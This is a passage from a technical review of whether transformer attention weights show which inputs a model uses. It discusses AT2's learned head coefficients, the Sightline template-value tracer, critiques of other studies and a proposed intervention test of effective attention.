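The tests so far compare fixed formulas. An alternative is to learn from interventions how much each head's attention weights reveal. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, call their version AT2. It uses standard attention without value vectors, and gives a source $s$ (a word or sentence in the prompt) the score

$$w_s = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\,\bar\alpha_s^{(\ell,h)},$$

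where $\bar\alpha_s^{(\ell,h)}$ is the total weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ puts on the source, averaged over the words of the response. The coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ are the same for every prompt.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 prompts with responses and ran each one 32 times, masking a random half of the sources by blocking attention to them in all heads and layers. They then chose the coefficients whose summed scores best predicted the probability of the original response. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but new prompts require no interventions.

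The method was tested on news summarization and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on tracing a reasoning model's answers back to its written thoughts. One test removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how much the response's log-probability fell. Another removed sources at random and checked whether summed scores correctly ranked the effects of the removals.

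AT2 did better than gradients and the plain average of attention across all heads. The average did especially poorly for Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 came close to a much slower method that fits a new linear model for every prompt, using many removals. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

These results show that standard attention contains a good deal of information about the effect of removal, and that averaging the heads loses much of it. A head's coefficient can partly correct for its short value vectors or its small effect on the answer. But the comparison favours AT2, because AT2 learned to predict the effects of the same kind of removal used in the test. The researchers also say that AT2 accounts only for first-order effects and ignores interactions between tokens, so it should have difficulty with duplicated content.

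The scores also have a practical use. On HotpotQA, where only two of the supplied passages matter, removing low-scoring passages and asking again improved the answers more than removing passages based on average attention did.

### Moving attention and looking for an effect

Dangal and Shakya's experiment, described earlier, averaged standard attention weights over all heads and layers. The 16–24% increase in attention to function tokens is relative, not a share of all attention. At a distance of five tokens, the average weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

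An increase of only 16–24% is surprisingly small. The strongest setting added 2 to every function token's score, which multiplies the score's exponential by about 7.4. In a row with 20% of its weight on function tokens, that would raise their share to 65%. For the increase to be as small as reported, function tokens would need to have had about 80% of the weight already. The starting figure for OPT-1.3B also equals the paper's average for *all* tokens at that distance, so the check may not have isolated function tokens.

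The paper also doesn't make clear which outcome it measured. It presents the results as effects on behaviour, but reports them as percentage-point changes in "degradation", a term it formally defines only for the decline of attention with distance. If the experiment measured that decline, the results are not evidence about the model's predictions.

A separate test measured behaviour. Each text contained four invented names in similar sentences, and the researchers recorded how often the model ranked the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84% of the time and the Llama model 58.5%. Attention also fell more steeply in the Llama model, so this difference is what the decline in attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya say it is the opposite.

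Within each model, though, retrieval improved with distance while average attention fell. This fits their view better, but changing the distance also changed the spacing between the sentences. The study gives little support to strong claims about whether attention weights control behaviour.

### Tracing which inputs reached an output

*Sightline* is about programs that fill in a prompt template and send it to a language model, and how to tell which of the filled-in values the response used. Xu and colleagues recorded three numbers from the standard attention weights for each value and each head: the average weight that the response's positions put on the value, the largest such weight, and the value's share of the head's attention to the prompt, excluding the first token. They then used a logistic regression on the logarithms of these numbers to predict whether the response used the value.

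The training data was one set of open-source programs, and the test programs came from 2,103 other groups of related repositories. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for used and unused values. Labeling every value as used would score about 47.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Granite 4.2 3B | Gemma 4 E2B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 86.0 | 84.1 | 86.7 | 81.1 |
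| Replace the value | 80.2 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 78.7 |
| Remove the value | 77.5 | 77.5 | 78.8 | 75.2 |
| AT2 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 75.9 | 75.3 |

Three other language models provided the correct answers by judging whether the response visibly reflected each value. AT2's own experiments used a different standard. AT2 learned to predict the effects of removal and *Sightline* learned to predict these judgments, so each did well on the standard it had trained for. When Xu and colleagues retrained AT2's coefficients on their labels, its scores rose to between 75.8 and 81.0. They attribute the remaining gap mainly to using logarithms of the weights.

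For a check that didn't rely on judgments, *Sightline* planted unique names, words, numbers and web links in prompts and kept the 476 responses that repeated them exactly. Its method identified the source every time. This is strong evidence that the method rarely misses copied text, but the check doesn't test for false alarms.

Averaging the heads in each layer lowered macro-F1 by 6.6 to 13.7 points, so keeping them separate was important here as well. Multiplying the weights by value norms brought no improvement on Qwen3-8B. This does not necessarily contradict the BERT results. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, and the regression already adjusts for each head's average level, so only differences in norm within a head could still help. Norms may therefore remain useful for someone who reads one head at a time without a trained classifier.

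Xu and colleagues also measured how much of a value's influence travels directly from its position to the response. On Qwen3-8B, this direct route accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of removing the value. The rest passed through other positions, so the weights on the original tokens don't show it.

### Results for different tasks

Classification of single texts is the least favourable case for standard attention, because many words indicate the same label. Standard attention seems to do better in question answering, where an answer often depends on one or two sentences, so the remaining text is less likely to make up for what was erased. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* reports that erasing the top-ranked vectors quickly changed an ordinary LSTM's answer on this task.

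Vashishth and colleagues' sentence-pair results need more caution. The researchers report that equal weights lowered performance by an average of 49.5% on pair tasks, 51.2% on translation and 0.1% on single texts (their table implies about 0.6% for single texts). But in their basic pair model, the classifier receives only a weighted average of the *first* text's vectors. The second text affects the result only through the attention weights, so making them equal hides that text from the classifier. Accuracy on SNLI fell to 33.9%, about what guessing among its three labels would give. The drop shows that this design can't work without attention, but it is weak evidence about whether the weights rank the first text's words correctly.

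In translation, altering a model's attention changes content words more often than function words. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, altered the attention of a German–English model, which still produced 68% of the function words but only 21% of the content words. A function word such as "the" is often predictable from the translation so far, while a noun usually has to come from the source sentence. A heatmap for a content word is therefore more likely to show something the model needed than one for a function word.

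Agreement is the only one of these tasks on which researchers have compared how well standard attention, norms, rollout and ALTI match the effects of changing the input.

### A test that includes effective attention

No published test appears to have compared effective attention with the other measures under the same intervention. Kobayashi and colleagues compared effective attention and norms with standard attention, but only by correlation. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses the phrase "effective attention weights" loosely for earlier methods such as rollout and norms, and its baselines don't include effective attention as Brunner and colleagues defined it.

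The agreement sentences would be a good starting point because the cue is known. They are too short for BERT-base to have a null space, so each one should go inside a passage of 300 to 500 tokens that contains no other clue to the answer. A second model should be decoder-only, with a separate projection for each row and texts that have many more tokens than its head dimension. The original short sentences could be used to check the code, since standard and effective attention should be identical on them.

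The experiment would score every token by standard attention, effective attention and norms. Because effective weights can be negative, it should try both their signed and absolute values. It would then apply four interventions:

- set one value vector to zero in one head, where norms should predict the movement exactly
- erase one weight and renormalize, again in one head
- block attention to one token in all heads and layers
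- replace the token in the input with several alternatives

For the last two, the outcome would be the change in the log-probability of the correct form. Every measure should use the same method of combining heads and layers, or the comparison will partly test that method. One way is to learn a coefficient for each head, as AT2 does, and then compare the measures' predictions on new texts. The coefficients would be learned separately for each measure, but from the same masked runs. Results for separators and first tokens should be reported separately from those for ordinary words, because deleting an attention sink can have a large effect that has little to do with its content.

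Some passages should also contain the cue sentence twice. In the earlier example with two duplicate tokens, effective attention gave the wrong effect for zeroing either one alone. But the two tokens' weights add up to 0.8 under both measures, which is how far the output moves if both are zeroed. Effective attention should therefore do worse than standard attention when one copy is zeroed and equally well when both are.

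The algebra doesn't predict how a replacement will change the answer's probability. If effective attention matched those changes better than norms did on ordinary words in long passages, that would be the first direct evidence that removing the null component makes attention weights a better guide to what the model uses.
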